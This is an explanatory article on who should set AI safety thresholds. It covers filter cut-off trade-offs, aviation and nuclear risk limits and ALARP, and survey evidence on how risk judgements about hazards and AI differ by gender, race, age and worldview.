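# Whose risk tolerance should set AI safety thresholds? Differences by gender, race, worldview and exposure

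## What an AI safety threshold is and where risk tolerance enters it

An AI safety threshold is the level of error, harm or capability beyond which an AI system must not be used or needs more safeguards. Companies and regulators set these thresholds for everyday products such as chatbots and for the most capable general-purpose models. People judge the same risk differently, and surveys find that part of the difference follows gender, race, exposure to harm and worldview. Worldview here means a person's general outlook on authority, equality and individual freedom, as measured by survey scales. In US surveys, white men on average rate many hazards as less risky than everyone else does, a much-studied pattern called the white male effect. A threshold that seems sensible to one group can seem reckless or overcautious to another, so whoever sets it chooses, knowingly or not, whose risk tolerance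 it reflects.

### A filter and its two errors

In an invented example, a chatbot receives a million messages a day, of which 1,000 come from people who want help hurting themselves or someone else. A filter scores each message for how likely it is to be harmful, and the chatbot refuses every message that scores above a cut-off. The filter lets some harmful messages through (missed harms) and blocks some harmless ones (false alarms), such as a nurse's question about overdoses. Lowering the cut-off reduces missed harms but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

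Suppose that at a strict setting the filter misses 50 of the harmful messages (5%) and blocks 19,980 of the harmless ones (2%). At a loose setting it misses 200 (20%) and blocks 1,998 (0.2%). The strict setting therefore catches 150 more harmful messages a day but blocks 17,982 more harmless ones, or about 120 for each additional harmful message caught. Engineers can establish all these figures and still not know which setting is right. Someone who thinks missing a harmful message is 500 times as bad as blocking a harmless one will want the strict setting, while someone who thinks it is 50 times as bad will want the loose one.

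The same holds for a single message. Let *p* be the probability that the message is harmful, and *r* the number of false alarms that a person considers as bad as one missed harm. The expected loss is *p* × *r* from letting the message through and 1 − *p* from blocking it, so blocking is better when *p* exceeds 1/(1 + *r*). With *r* at 50, the filter should block anything with more than about a 2% chance of being harmful; with *r* at 500, anything above about 0.2%. Test data can supply *p*, but *r* has to come from someone's judgement. The formula is simplified, since it treats all missed harms as equally bad and considers only averages. A better filter would make both errors rarer and leave less to disagree about, but someone still has to choose the cut-off as long as some harmless messages score as high as some harmful ones.

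### Perception, tolerance, aversion, exposure, susceptibility

Anyone setting a limit needs to distinguish several concepts that everyday speech often confuses. Risk perception is how large or serious a person judges a risk to be. Risk tolerance is the highest level of a risk that a person would accept in a particular setting, given the potential gain. Risk aversion is a preference for a safer option over a gamble with the same or a better expected outcome, such as choosing a certain £45 over a coin toss that pays £100 or nothing. Exposure is how often and how severely a system's errors could harm a person. Susceptibility is how badly a given exposure harms that person, as distinct from how much the person fears it.

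Suppose two mothers have daughters who each use the same chatbot for an hour a day and would be equally harmed by a bad answer. Both mothers are generally cautious, and both guess that the chatbot's filter misses one harmful message in twenty. One would accept at most one miss in fifty. The other would accept one in ten, because her daughter relies on the chatbot for schoolwork and a stricter filter would keep refusing her biology questions. The mothers differ only in their risk tolerance, so their disagreement would not show up in a survey of how dangerous people think the chatbot is.

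Conversely, two people may both accept a threshold of one miss in fifty but disagree about whether the product meets it. Better testing could settle that disagreement, at least in principle, but it would not settle the one between the two mothers.

### Three kinds of threshold

An error rate for a product, such as the share of harms the filter misses, is the easiest kind of limit to check, because testers can run the product on examples that people have already labelled and count the mistakes. But an error rate alone is a poor measure of harm, since missing 5% of requests for help with poisoning someone is much more serious than missing 5% of insults.

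A limit can instead be set on the probability of serious harm, for example the yearly chance that a system causes a death. Safety-critical industries work this way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes them as combining the severity of a harm with its likelihood, within a specific intended use. This kind of limit comes closest to what people worry about, but it requires a probability estimate, which a new technology's short accident record may not support.

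Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly use capability levels as a stand-in for risk. When a model reaches a stated level of performance, the developer must add particular safeguards. A company might decide that any model able to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen needs tighter access controls. This is practical because a laboratory can test a capability before release, when any estimate of the probability of a catastrophe may be little better than a guess. But harm also depends on how many people try to cause it and on what else stands in their way. If the number of would-be attackers doubles, the risk roughly doubles, but the measured capability does not change. Ziosi and colleagues make a similar objection. They argue that capability thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often leave out its context, which makes the safeguards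 harder to justify and calibrate. They also think these thresholds are poorly suited to harms that a performance test does not reveal, such as breaches of fundamental rights.

A capability threshold reflects risk tolerance only indirectly. Someone has judged the risk below the threshold to be acceptable, but the threshold doesn't include a figure for that risk that an outsider could accept or reject.

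Developers sometimes measure marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to a chosen baseline such as a competitor's model or their own previous one. European transport regulation has a similar principle, under which a new system may pose no more risk than the existing state of the art. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when baselines shift, total risk can rise undetected. A relative limit also carries over whatever risk tolerance went into the baseline, even if nobody ever examined it.

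### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Older industries have put numbers on acceptable risk for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failures of an airliner's systems by severity and requires more severe failures to be less likely. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance circular for manufacturers, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a condition must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour, and no single failure may cause it. The FAA treats these figures as an aid to engineering judgement, so a design that meets them may still need more evidence that it is safe.

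Aviation's one-in-a-billion threshold rests partly on a decision about how much risk is acceptable. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives a derivation that starts from the accident record, in which aircraft systems accounted for about four accidents per 10 million flight hours. The decision was to improve on this by aiming for less than one per 10 million. A typical large aircraft was assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each was allowed a hundredth of the total, or one per billion flight hours.

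In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses two risk levels. A risk above the upper level is unacceptable, one below the lower level is broadly acceptable, and one between them is tolerable under certain conditions. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) and the consultation draft of their replacement, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), use the same values, listed below.

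| Risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a nuclear worker, per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Death of a member of the public, per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Accidents at one nuclear site killing 100 or more people, per year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Each catastrophic failure condition of a US airliner, per flight hour | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 | no such level |

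These thresholds can be compared only when they are in the same units. Ziosi and colleagues give the British figures for the public per plant-year, but ONR defines them as the yearly risk of death to a person off the site from all the accidents that could happen there, however many facilities it holds. The aviation figure also has to be converted before it can be compared with the nuclear ones. If an aircraft has 100 catastrophic failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, a passenger who spends 100 hours a year on board faces a yearly chance of about 1 in 100,000 of a catastrophic accident. A flight attendant who spends 900 hours a year on board faces nine times that risk, about 1 in 11,000, which is close to the level that ONR calls unacceptable for the public.

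### As low as reasonably practicable

Even when risks are below the upper level, British law requires employers to reduce them "so far as is reasonably practicable", a duty that regulators usually express as keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An operator starts with recognised good practice, then looks for further measures to lower the risk and adopts each one unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. ONR notes that the duty still applies below the broadly acceptable level, although inspectors do not normally press for more there.

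In 2001, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), valued preventing one death at about £1 million for cost-benefit analysis. If a measure costs £3 million and would on average prevent one death over the life of a plant, its cost is three times its benefit. UKOPA (2025), guidance from Britain's onshore pipeline operators, notes that HSE requires the disproportion to be gross before a measure can be left out, but does not define "gross". It suggests looking at what others did in comparable circumstances. The £1 million figure is also open to revision. It came from the appraisal of road schemes, and HSE thought higher values appropriate for risks to which people appear to have a high aversion. At £2 million, the measure's cost would be one and a half times its benefit. Public feeling about a hazard can therefore change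 which safety measures the law requires, even if the hazard stays the same.

HSE acknowledged this, writing that success in such decisions lies in reflecting the "ethical and value preferences of society at large". It gave the example of outdoor activity centres. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing commercial providers in 1996, although the historic risk of death was low and it normally reserved licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. Public consultation had confirmed that people wanted the controls.

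People within "society at large" disagree a good deal, and HSE's criteria do not resolve their disagreement. An equity-based criterion gives every individual a right to a certain level of protection, so a risk above the maximum is unacceptable whatever its benefits. A utility-based criterion weighs the cost of reducing a risk against the gain. British practice combines the two. Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, inspectors judge individual risk for hypothetical people at greatest risk, which would give a different answer from averaging over the population.

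People in Britain disagree about who should decide what risks society tolerates. HSE first published guidelines on tolerable nuclear risk in 1988, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station called for them. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that a taskforce on nuclear regulation has since argued that the government, not individual regulators, must define the national standard. In March 2026 the government told the UK Parliament that it would convene an independent expert panel on the framework, and according to the law firm Reed Smith it will also define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. ONR (2026) was still waiting for the panel's findings in late July. Meanwhile, it proposed that inspectors not seek improvements where the radiation dose to people off site is below 0.1 millisieverts a year, up from 0.02. It cited the accuracy of dose measurement,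 the doses expected around old and new plants, and the best use of regulatory attention.

AI has no settled framework of this kind. A developer could borrow a technique called risk bearing capacity, which Ziosi and colleagues list among the standard methods. It estimates how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. The tolerance it uses is therefore the company's, which may have little to do with what users, or people who never touch the product, would accept.

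A limit that reflects those people's risk tolerance takes more work to set. The first step is to measure how groups differ in their judgements of risk and find out why, since a difference that comes from greater exposure may call for a different response than one that comes from worldview. The second is to measure tolerance for the particular errors AI systems make, which general questions about danger do not capture. Someone must then decide which differences should count and choose an aggregation rule, which turns many people's tolerances into one limit. The rule may average them, protect the most risk-averse, or give more weight to the most exposed. The last step is to calculate the number each rule produces and compare it with the limits that developers and regulators already apply.

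## Measuring how risk judgments differ between groups

The white male effect goes back to a telephone survey about environmental health that Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994) reported in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*. Between November 1992 and January 1993, interviewers asked a random sample of 1,512 English-speaking people in the United States how large a health risk each of 25 hazards posed to the American public. The hazards included nuclear power, pesticides, smoking, stress and storms. Answers scored 1 for "almost no health risk", 2 for slight, 3 for moderate and 4 for high risk, and each person's average across the list was their overall hazard score.

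White men rated all 25 hazards lower than white women and nonwhite women did, and 20 of the 25 lower than nonwhite men did, by statistically significant margins. Even so, 56% of white men called smoking a high risk, and 49% said the same of nuclear waste. Dozens of earlier studies had found that men see less risk than women, but surprisingly, this gap almost disappeared among nonwhite people. Nonwhite men and women differed clearly only on stress.

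The finding about nonwhite people comes from only 97 men and 117 women, so the survey could easily have missed a modest gender gap among them. It is much better evidence that white men and white women differ than that nonwhite men and women agree.

### Who the 246 men were

White men made up more than two-thirds of the quarter of respondents with the lowest hazard scores, but some white men had high scores. To find out which white men accounted for the group's lower average, Flynn and colleagues ranked all 616 by hazard score. They then removed them one at a time, starting from the lowest, until the average of those left matched that of the 873 women and nonwhite men in the sample. They had to remove 246 white men, or 40% of the group.

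The procedure cannot show that white men divide into a majority who see risk as everyone else does and a separate minority who barely see it at all. Suppose one school class scores a few marks lower than another across the board. Removing its lowest-scoring pupils one by one will eventually raise the average of the rest to the other class's, even if those pupils differ from their classmates only in their marks. The same method will produce a "subgroup" from any gap between two overlapping groups.

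The size of the subgroup can be predicted from the size of the gap. Suppose hazard scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average), and the white men's average is *d* standard deviations lower. Removing the lowest-scoring fraction *q* of white men raises their average by φ(*z*)/(1 − *q*) standard deviations, where *z* is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction *q* below it and φ(*z*) is the curve's height there. The two groups' averages match when this rise equals *d*.

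In the 1994 data, the correlation between being a white man and the hazard score was 0.33 in size, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.7. The formula gives a *q* of about 0.44. If both groups' scores followed ordinary bell curves, with no special type of man in either, Flynn and colleagues would therefore have set aside about 44% of the white men, close to the 40% they did set aside. The match is only approximate because real scores on a four-point scale do not follow a bell curve exactly. Evidence for a distinct type would have to come from something other than this percentage, such as a second peak at the low end of the distribution.

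A third of the people in the low range of hazard scores were women or nonwhite men. Flynn and colleagues counted 101 white women, 16 nonwhite men and 7 nonwhite women who scored below the highest-scoring of the 246 white men in that range.

On average, the 246 did have a recognisable outlook. Among them, 48% were politically conservative, compared with 33% of everyone else in the sample, and 63% trusted the experts who build and run nuclear plants, compared with 40%. But more than half were not conservative. The comparison group also included the 124 other low scorers, so it is unclear from these figures whether the attitudes are specific to low-risk white men or common to low-risk people in general.

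Later papers report a smaller subgroup. *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (2000) attributes the 1994 result mainly to 30% of white men, and *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, a working paper by Dan Kahan and colleagues, puts the group at around one-third. Neither figure matches 246 out of 616 (40%). The 246 were about 35% of all 713 men in the sample, which might explain "one-third", but the 30% has no obvious source in the 1994 counts. The figure to use is 40%, provided it is not read as a count of people of a distinct type.

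### Replications and exceptions

A second national survey, conducted between September 1997 and February 1998, included extra interviews in Hispanic, African-American and Asian communities. In *Discrimination, Vulnerability, and Justice in the Face of Risk*, Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004) analysed answers about 19 hazards from 1,192 people, 520 of them nonwhite. White men again gave the lowest ratings on every hazard except motor vehicles, which white and nonwhite men rated about equally.

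When Satterfield and colleagues repeated the removal procedure, they had to remove 48% of white men before the averages matched. By the bell-curve formula, that corresponds to a gap of nearly 0.8 standard deviations. A slightly wider gap on a different list of hazards is therefore enough to explain the rise from 40% to 48%, without assuming a new subgroup of white men.

The larger nonwhite sample also showed that nonwhite women rated 11 hazards higher than white women did and 10 higher than nonwhite men did. Under a stricter test that adjusts for the number of comparisons, the difference from nonwhite men held for only 2 hazards. The near-absence of a gender gap among nonwhite people in 1994 may therefore partly reflect how few of them took part, though the extent of the gap depends on the test. *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, which drew on the same survey, concluded that the contrast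 between white men and others was more complex than it had first seemed.

The results for Asian Americans are one complication. African-American and Hispanic women gave higher average ratings than men of the same group on 13 of the 19 hazards, but Asian women did so on only 5. *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* also cites earlier research in which Asian men resembled white men in how they saw certain risks. If that holds more widely, "white male effect" is a poor name for the pattern because some Asian men share it.

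National samples also mix people who live beside chemical plants with people who live far from them. Marshall's *Gender, race, and perceived environmental risk* (2004) surveyed residents of "Cancer Alley", the heavily polluted stretch of the Mississippi between Baton Rouge and New Orleans. Women there saw environmental risks as more serious than men did, and Black residents saw them as more serious than white residents did. Most of the difference came from white men, who accepted the risks, and Black women, who did not. Both groups still differed from other residents after Marshall adjusted for other characteristics. However, Satterfield and colleagues cite research by Greenberg and Schneider that found no gender difference among people living in stressed neighbourhoods with several hazards. Shared exposure to pollution may make men's and women's risk judgments more similar in some places,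 but evidently not everywhere.

A more recent survey, on climate change, also compares risk perception by both race and gender. Chisty (2026), in *The Social Distribution of Climate Change Risk Perception*, used answers from 5,620 US adults to build a scale from 1 to 4, on which higher scores mean greater perceived risk. African-American women had a predicted score of 3.27 and African-American men 3.16, a gap of 0.11. Women of all other races together scored 3.02, about 0.30 higher than the model implies for men of those races. As in 1994, the gender gap was smaller in the minority group. However, Chisty's comparison group combines white people with Hispanic and Asian people, so the result provides little evidence about white men in particular.

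### The pattern in opinions about AI

These hazards are mostly physical and familiar, and a pattern that holds for pesticides may not hold for chatbots. The best test so far is a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US research organisation, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Pew asked whether AI's effect on society over the next 20 years would be positive, negative or equally both, and people could also answer that they were not sure. The last column of the table below gives the margin of sampling error in percentage points.

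| Group | Negative | Equally both | Positive | Not sure | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 36% | 30% | 22% | 12% | ±2.3 |
| Women | 43% | 31% | 11% | 15% | ±2.1 |
| White | 43% | 30% | 15% | 12% | ±1.9 |
| Hispanic | 36% | 29% | 18% | 18% | ±4.4 |
| Black | 35% | 32% | 15% | 18% | ±4.9 |
| Asian | 24% | 38% | 30% | 8% | ±5.6 |
| Ages 18–29 | 48% | 30% | 14% | 8% | ±4.3 |
| Ages 30–49 | 39% | 32% | 17% | 12% | ±2.6 |
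| Ages 50–64 | 38% | 31% | 18% | 12% | ±2.9 |
| Ages 65 and over | 35% | 29% | 15% | 21% | ±3.0 |

The gender gap carries over to AI. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) found that women were seven points more likely than men to expect AI to have a negative effect and only half as likely to expect a positive one. It also found that 68% of women and 58% of men think AI is advancing too quickly. Knowing more about the technology does not seem to remove the gap. In Pew results from April 2025, 31% of men and 18% of women in the general public expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 81% of men and 64% of women among AI experts.

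The racial pattern found for other risks does not carry over to AI. White adults were the most negative about AI, and Asian adults were the only group in which more people expected good than harm from it. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* that the difference for Asian adults persisted after they accounted for gender, age, income and education. Their Asian sample included only English speakers, who may differ from other Asian Americans.

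Part of the gap between Black and white adults comes from people who gave no opinion. Among those who chose an answer, 49% of white adults and 43% of Black adults expected a negative effect on society, so the gap falls from eight points to six. Pew also asked about AI's effect on people personally, and 27% of Black adults and 18% of white adults were unsure. On that question, 33% of white adults and 26% of Black adults gave negative answers. Leaving out the unsure shrinks this gap to about five points, which is too small to be confident about with samples of this size. Still, neither question shows Black adults to be more negative than white adults, which is the pattern the hazard surveys would have led one to expect.

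Pew's chapters report race and gender separately, but the figures make it very unlikely that white men are the least negative group. White women would have to be negative enough to make white adults the most negative group overall. White people are roughly six in ten US adults. Even if they accounted for the entire gender gap, the gap among them would be about 12 points, with about 37% of white men and 49% of white women expecting a negative effect. White men would then be about as negative as Black and Hispanic adults, and far more negative than Asian adults. For white men to fall well below everyone else, nonwhite men would have to be much more negative than nonwhite women, reversing the usual gender gap.

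Other surveys have had similar results for race, at least on general attitudes to AI. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, recruited 12,933 Americans online between May 2023 and August 2024 and asked them to give a metaphor for AI and say how much they trusted it. To the researchers' surprise, people of colour tended to trust AI more. Haimson (2025), in *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively*, describes a survey of over 700 people in which Black participants had more positive attitudes to AI than white participants. Haimson cautions that this does not mean AI works well for Black communities, and suggests it may reflect a hopeful or pragmatic openness to the technology despite its harms.

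The older pattern can reappear when a survey asks about a particular harm. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes to AI, cites a 2023 survey by Beets and colleagues in which Black respondents were more worried than white respondents that AI would increase discrimination based on health risks. Someone can be hopeful about AI in general and still expect a health insurer's model to treat them unfairly, so a company setting an error limit for a medical product would learn more from Beets's question than from Pew's.

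### Age, and how quickly opinions move

In Pew's February survey, adults under 30 were the most negative about AI's effect on society and those over 65 were the least negative. Much of the difference among older groups again comes from how many people were unsure. Excluding unsure respondents, about 44% of each of the three groups over 30 expected a negative effect, compared with 52% of those under 30.

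Four months later, Pew instead asked 3,488 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. This time people over 65 were the most concerned. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 59% of them were more concerned than excited, against 55% of adults under 30, 51% of those aged 30 to 49 and 47% of those aged 50 to 64. The two questions measure different things, since a 75-year-old may be uneasy about AI today without having any view on how it will have affected society by 2046.

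Age groups rank differently again when surveys measure trust. Cheng and colleagues found that older Americans tended to trust AI more, during a period when Pew found older respondents much more likely than younger ones to be concerned about it. The two results may not conflict, because Cheng and colleagues recruited participants from an online platform, where older people may be unusually comfortable with technology. Still, someone could find a survey to support the claim that older people are the most cautious group, or the claim that they are the least.

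Concern has also grown quickly. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, and the share among all adults rose from 37% to 52%. The seven-point gap between men and women in February 2026 is small by comparison. A limit based on any group's level of concern in 2021 would already be out of date.

### Results from outside the United States

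The white male effect was first found in the United States, and it does not generalize well to other countries. Olofsson and Öhman (2015), in *Vulnerability, values and heterogeneity*, found that gender mattered less in Sweden than US studies would suggest. Swedish men rated familiar and dreaded risks lower than women did, but they rated risks under a person's own control higher.

*RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* reports a survey of more than 2,150 people in Germany and Greece, who rated how threatened they felt by electromagnetic fields from sources such as mobile phones. Women felt more threatened than men in both countries, and the gap was wider in Greece, but country had a much larger effect than gender. Partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after excluding what the other factors explain, was about 0.02 for gender and 0.26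 for country. A Greek man's and a Greek woman's ratings were likely to be much closer to each other than either was to the rating of a German of the same sex. If a company sold one product with the same safety setting in both countries, which country's public it consulted would matter far more than the balance of men and women.

*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), a British study, combined people's concerns about AI's effects on mental health, the climate, privacy and jobs into one index and tested how well it predicted their use of generative AI. The gender gap in use varied greatly with age, education and digital skills. Among middle-aged adults, concern about risk was the strongest predictor of frequent use for both men and women. Among older adults, it was the strongest predictor for women and the second strongest for men.

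If worried people use AI less, a developer that consults only its own regular users will underestimate public concern. Pew found that American men and women are now about equally likely to use chatbots at all (50% and 47%), but 27% of men and 20% of women use them every day. A survey of only daily users would therefore be about 57% men, and it would miss many of the most worried people of both sexes.

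### What group averages can tell someone setting a limit

Groups can differ on average and still overlap a great deal. In the 1997–98 survey, race and gender together explained about 13% of the variation in people's overall hazard scores. Most of the rest was variation among people of the same race and gender.

The overlap is just as wide for AI. Suppose one man and one woman are picked at random from the people who gave Pew an opinion about AI's effect on society. Based on the percentages in the table, there is about a 39% chance that the woman is more negative, a 25% chance that the man is, and a 36% chance that they give the same answer. Gender is therefore a poor guide to a person's opinion. The overlap also limits how much an unbalanced sample distorts an average. In a panel that was 80% men, about 37% would expect harm, compared with just under 40% in a balanced panel.

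Broad categories can be more misleading. The 214 nonwhite people in the 1994 survey included 113 Black and 58 Hispanic respondents but only 15 Asian ones, so its "nonwhite" average is almost no guide to how Asian Americans judge risk. In Pew's AI results, the 11-point difference between Black and Asian adults is larger than the one between men and women, and a single nonwhite figure would hide it. *Racial Differences in Perceptions of Air Pollution Health Risk*, a study of the Houston area, found that Black and Hispanic residents saw more risk than both white residents and other minorities did. Gender categories have the same problem. In Haimson's survey, women were more negative about AI than men, but nonbinary people were the most negative, which a survey offering only two genders would have missed. Disabled people were also more negative than others, a difference that surveys reporting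 only gender, race and age don't show.

Comparing finer categories requires much larger samples. Pew interviewed 505 Black adults, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points. If half were men and half were women, each group would have a margin of about 7 points, and the difference between them would have a margin of about 10. A gender gap of the size Pew found in the whole population could not be reliably distinguished from sampling error. An organisation that wants to know how Black women differ from Black men in their views on AI has to recruit extra members of both groups from the start, as the 1997–98 survey did for race.

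The answers are also hard to interpret. A "moderate" risk has no number attached, so two people may use the same word for very different probabilities, or different words for the same one. Some answers may not be about risk. The statistician Andrew Gelman raised this problem in a 2005 blog post, *the white male*, about the survey by Kahan and colleagues, which asked whether women who get abortions put their health in danger. Someone who opposes abortion might agree for political reasons, whatever they think of the medical evidence. AI may be becoming a political issue too. In Pew's February survey, 43% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans, including people who lean towards each party, expected it to harm society.

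The main limitation of these surveys is that they measure concern, which is closer to risk perception than to risk tolerance. The 1994 interviews did include one statement about tolerance, that society may impose a very small risk on people without their consent. Of the 246 low-risk white men, 32% agreed, compared with 21% of everyone else, so most did not agree even in the group that saw the least danger. Pew let respondents say that AI would harm society, but did not ask whether they would accept a filter that misses one in twenty requests for self-harm instructions, or how many harmless questions they would let it block to catch one more such request.

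## Why groups judge risk differently

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for these gaps. One group may dislike gambles more than another, be more exposed or vulnerable to harm, have less trust in, and less power over, the people who manage a hazard, or hold a worldview that makes certain dangers easier to believe in. More than one can be true.

A factor can explain a gap between two groups only if the groups differ on it and it changes how people judge the risk. Multiplying the size of that difference by the size of the effect shows roughly how much the factor contributes. Suppose 70% of women and 50% of men are risk-averse, and risk-averse people of either sex rate a hazard one point higher on a ten-point scale. Risk aversion then contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points to the gap between men and women. If the whole gap is half a point, the other 0.3 points must come from something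 else.

### General risk aversion

In November 2023, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues surveyed 3,049 people in the United States and Canada about generative AI, and they published the results in *PNAS Nexus* in January 2026. According to Caltech, where one of the researchers works, the respondents came from YouGov's opt-in polling panel, so they were volunteers, not a random sample.

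The survey asked people how strongly they agreed, from 0 to 10, that AI's risks outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. Both averages are slightly below the scale's midpoint. The women's average is about 11% higher than the men's. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) wrongly reports this as women being 11% "more likely" to think the risks outweigh the benefits.

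Borwein and colleagues measured risk aversion by offering a choice between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000, which are worth the same on average. They classed anyone who took the guaranteed money as risk-averse. More women than men took it. Men and women who chose the gamble saw similar risk in AI, and a clear gender gap appeared only among the risk-averse.

This supports a role for risk aversion, but not the simplest explanation, that women worry more about AI only because more of them are risk-averse. If that were the only reason, risk-averse men and risk-averse women would give the same ratings. The lottery question may be too coarse. Someone who would accept $950 in place of the gamble and someone who would accept $400 both take the guaranteed $1,000, although the second is far more risk-averse. If more of the women are like the second person, the women classed as risk-averse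 are more averse on average than the men classed the same way. Alternatively, risk aversion may matter more to people who have more to lose from AI.

The survey also included an experiment in which participants read about a company considering generative AI. The researchers varied the stated chance that the AI would create more jobs than it destroyed, from 100% down to 30%. Men and women supported adoption about equally at 100%, but at 30% women's average support was 2.63 out of 5, compared with 2.98 for men. ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men* reports that women's support for government regulation also depended on the job outlook, while men's barely changed.

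Because the researchers controlled which odds each person read, the experiment shows that worse odds reduce women's support more than men's. It also comes closer than most surveys to measuring risk tolerance. Everyone in the 30% condition read the same figure, so if they believed it, the gap between women's and men's support reflects how much risk they would accept rather than how likely they thought job losses were.

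The experiment can't show why women react more strongly, because the researchers did not assign gender, risk aversion or exposure. Magistro told Northeastern Global News that the result "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty". But cutting the chance of job gains from 100% to 30% makes the outcome worse on average as well as less certain, so someone who simply cares more about jobs would also withdraw support. If uncertainty alone mattered, the gender gap should be the same at 70% as at 30%, because a yes-or-no outcome is equally unpredictable at both. A better test of risk aversion would keep the average constant, for example by comparing a certain gain of ten jobs with an even chance of gaining twenty or none.

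Some of the gap between women and men may come from how they see AI's benefits. In open-ended answers, women were six to seven percentage points more likely than men to say they didn't know what the benefits are, and two to three points more likely to say they were unsure or that there are none. Someone who sees no benefit in a technology has no reason to accept any risk from it, even if she readily takes risks with money.

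There is also evidence that a general aversion to risk does not fully explain the gender difference. If it did, women should be more anxious than men about most of the harms AI might do. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* reports a comparison of 1,151 men and women on nine AI-related scales. Women scored higher on what the researchers call technoparanoia and on fear of a machine revolt, while men scored higher on anxiety about interacting with AI and, slightly, on anxiety about losing their jobs to it (2.95 against 2.83). Four of the nine scales showed no statistically significant difference.

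### Exposure and vulnerability

Women may see more risk in AI because it threatens them more. They hold more of the administrative, clerical and service jobs that AI could disrupt, and fewer of the technical jobs in which it creates opportunities. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* that Borwein and colleagues used education and occupation as stand-ins for this exposure. Consistent with this explanation, university graduates of both sexes saw less risk than non-graduates.

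Women still saw more risk than men with the same level of education. Fortune (2026) reports that this was true both of women whose jobs AI complements and of women whose jobs it might automate. Exposure, at least as the survey measured it, therefore explains differences in worry among women better than it explains the gap between women and men.

Education is also a questionable measure of exposure. The researchers reasoned that educated people adapt more easily to the changes AI brings, but adaptability is closer to susceptibility than to exposure. Two clerks may be equally likely to lose their jobs to a chatbot, but the one with a degree may find another job sooner. Education also tends to go with income and familiarity with technology, either of which could affect people's answers. A company that wanted to measure exposure to its own system's errors would do better to record how often members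 of each group encounter them and what happens afterwards.

For older hazards, the most detailed test concerns how vulnerable people feel. Satterfield and colleagues built an index of vulnerability from six questions in the 1997–98 survey. In four, respondents agreed or disagreed that they often feel discriminated against, that their whole world feels as if it is falling apart, that people like them aren't benefiting from economic growth, and that they have very little control over risks to their health. In the other two, they rated their own health and the medical care available to them. A second index combined four statements about environmental injustice, such as that hazardous facilities are more common in minority communities.

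The researchers then used regression to estimate how strongly each factor predicts risk perception when the others are held constant. The coefficients below are in standard deviations, and higher values mean that women, nonwhite people, or people who score higher on an index see more risk.

| Factors included | Gender | Race | Vulnerability | Injustice | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
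| Gender and race only | 0.28 | 0.22 | – | – | 13% |
| Both indices added | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 23% |
| Education, income, age, politics and church attendance also added | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 26% |

Adding the two indices cut the coefficient for race by more than half but the coefficient for gender by only about a seventh, because felt vulnerability differs much more by race than by gender. About half of nonwhite men and nonwhite women said they often felt discriminated against, compared with 18% of white men and 21% of white women. On the full index, which runs from 1 to 4, white men averaged 1.96, white women 2.05, nonwhite men 2.24 and nonwhite women 2.30. The 0.09 difference between white men and white women is too small to explain much of the gap in how they judge hazards.

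White men who scored high on both indices rated hazards about the same as everyone else did. Satterfield and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive because there were just 34 such men. Still, it shows that some white men see as much danger as other groups do, and that those men tend to feel vulnerable.

However, the indices may partly measure the same thing as the hazard ratings. Someone who thinks chemical plants are dangerous is likely to feel little control over risks to their health, and also to agree that the government should keep hazardous facilities out of minority communities. The answers would then correlate even if feeling vulnerable had no effect on risk perception. The six vulnerability questions were also only loosely related to one another, with a reliability of 0.65 out of a maximum of 1, which the researchers acknowledge is lower than desirable. The vulnerability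 index records how people feel about their circumstances, so it cannot show whether those who feel most vulnerable are the ones a hazard would harm most.

### Trust and power

Flynn and colleagues suggested in 1994 that white men see less risk because they create, manage, control and benefit from more of the technologies being judged. The 1997–98 survey gives this some support. Among the white men with the lowest hazard ratings, 58% had household incomes above $45,000, compared with 33% of everyone else in the sample. These men were also less willing to share control. 47% disagreed that people living near a nuclear plant should be able to vote to close it if they think it is unsafe, compared with 15% of everyone else.

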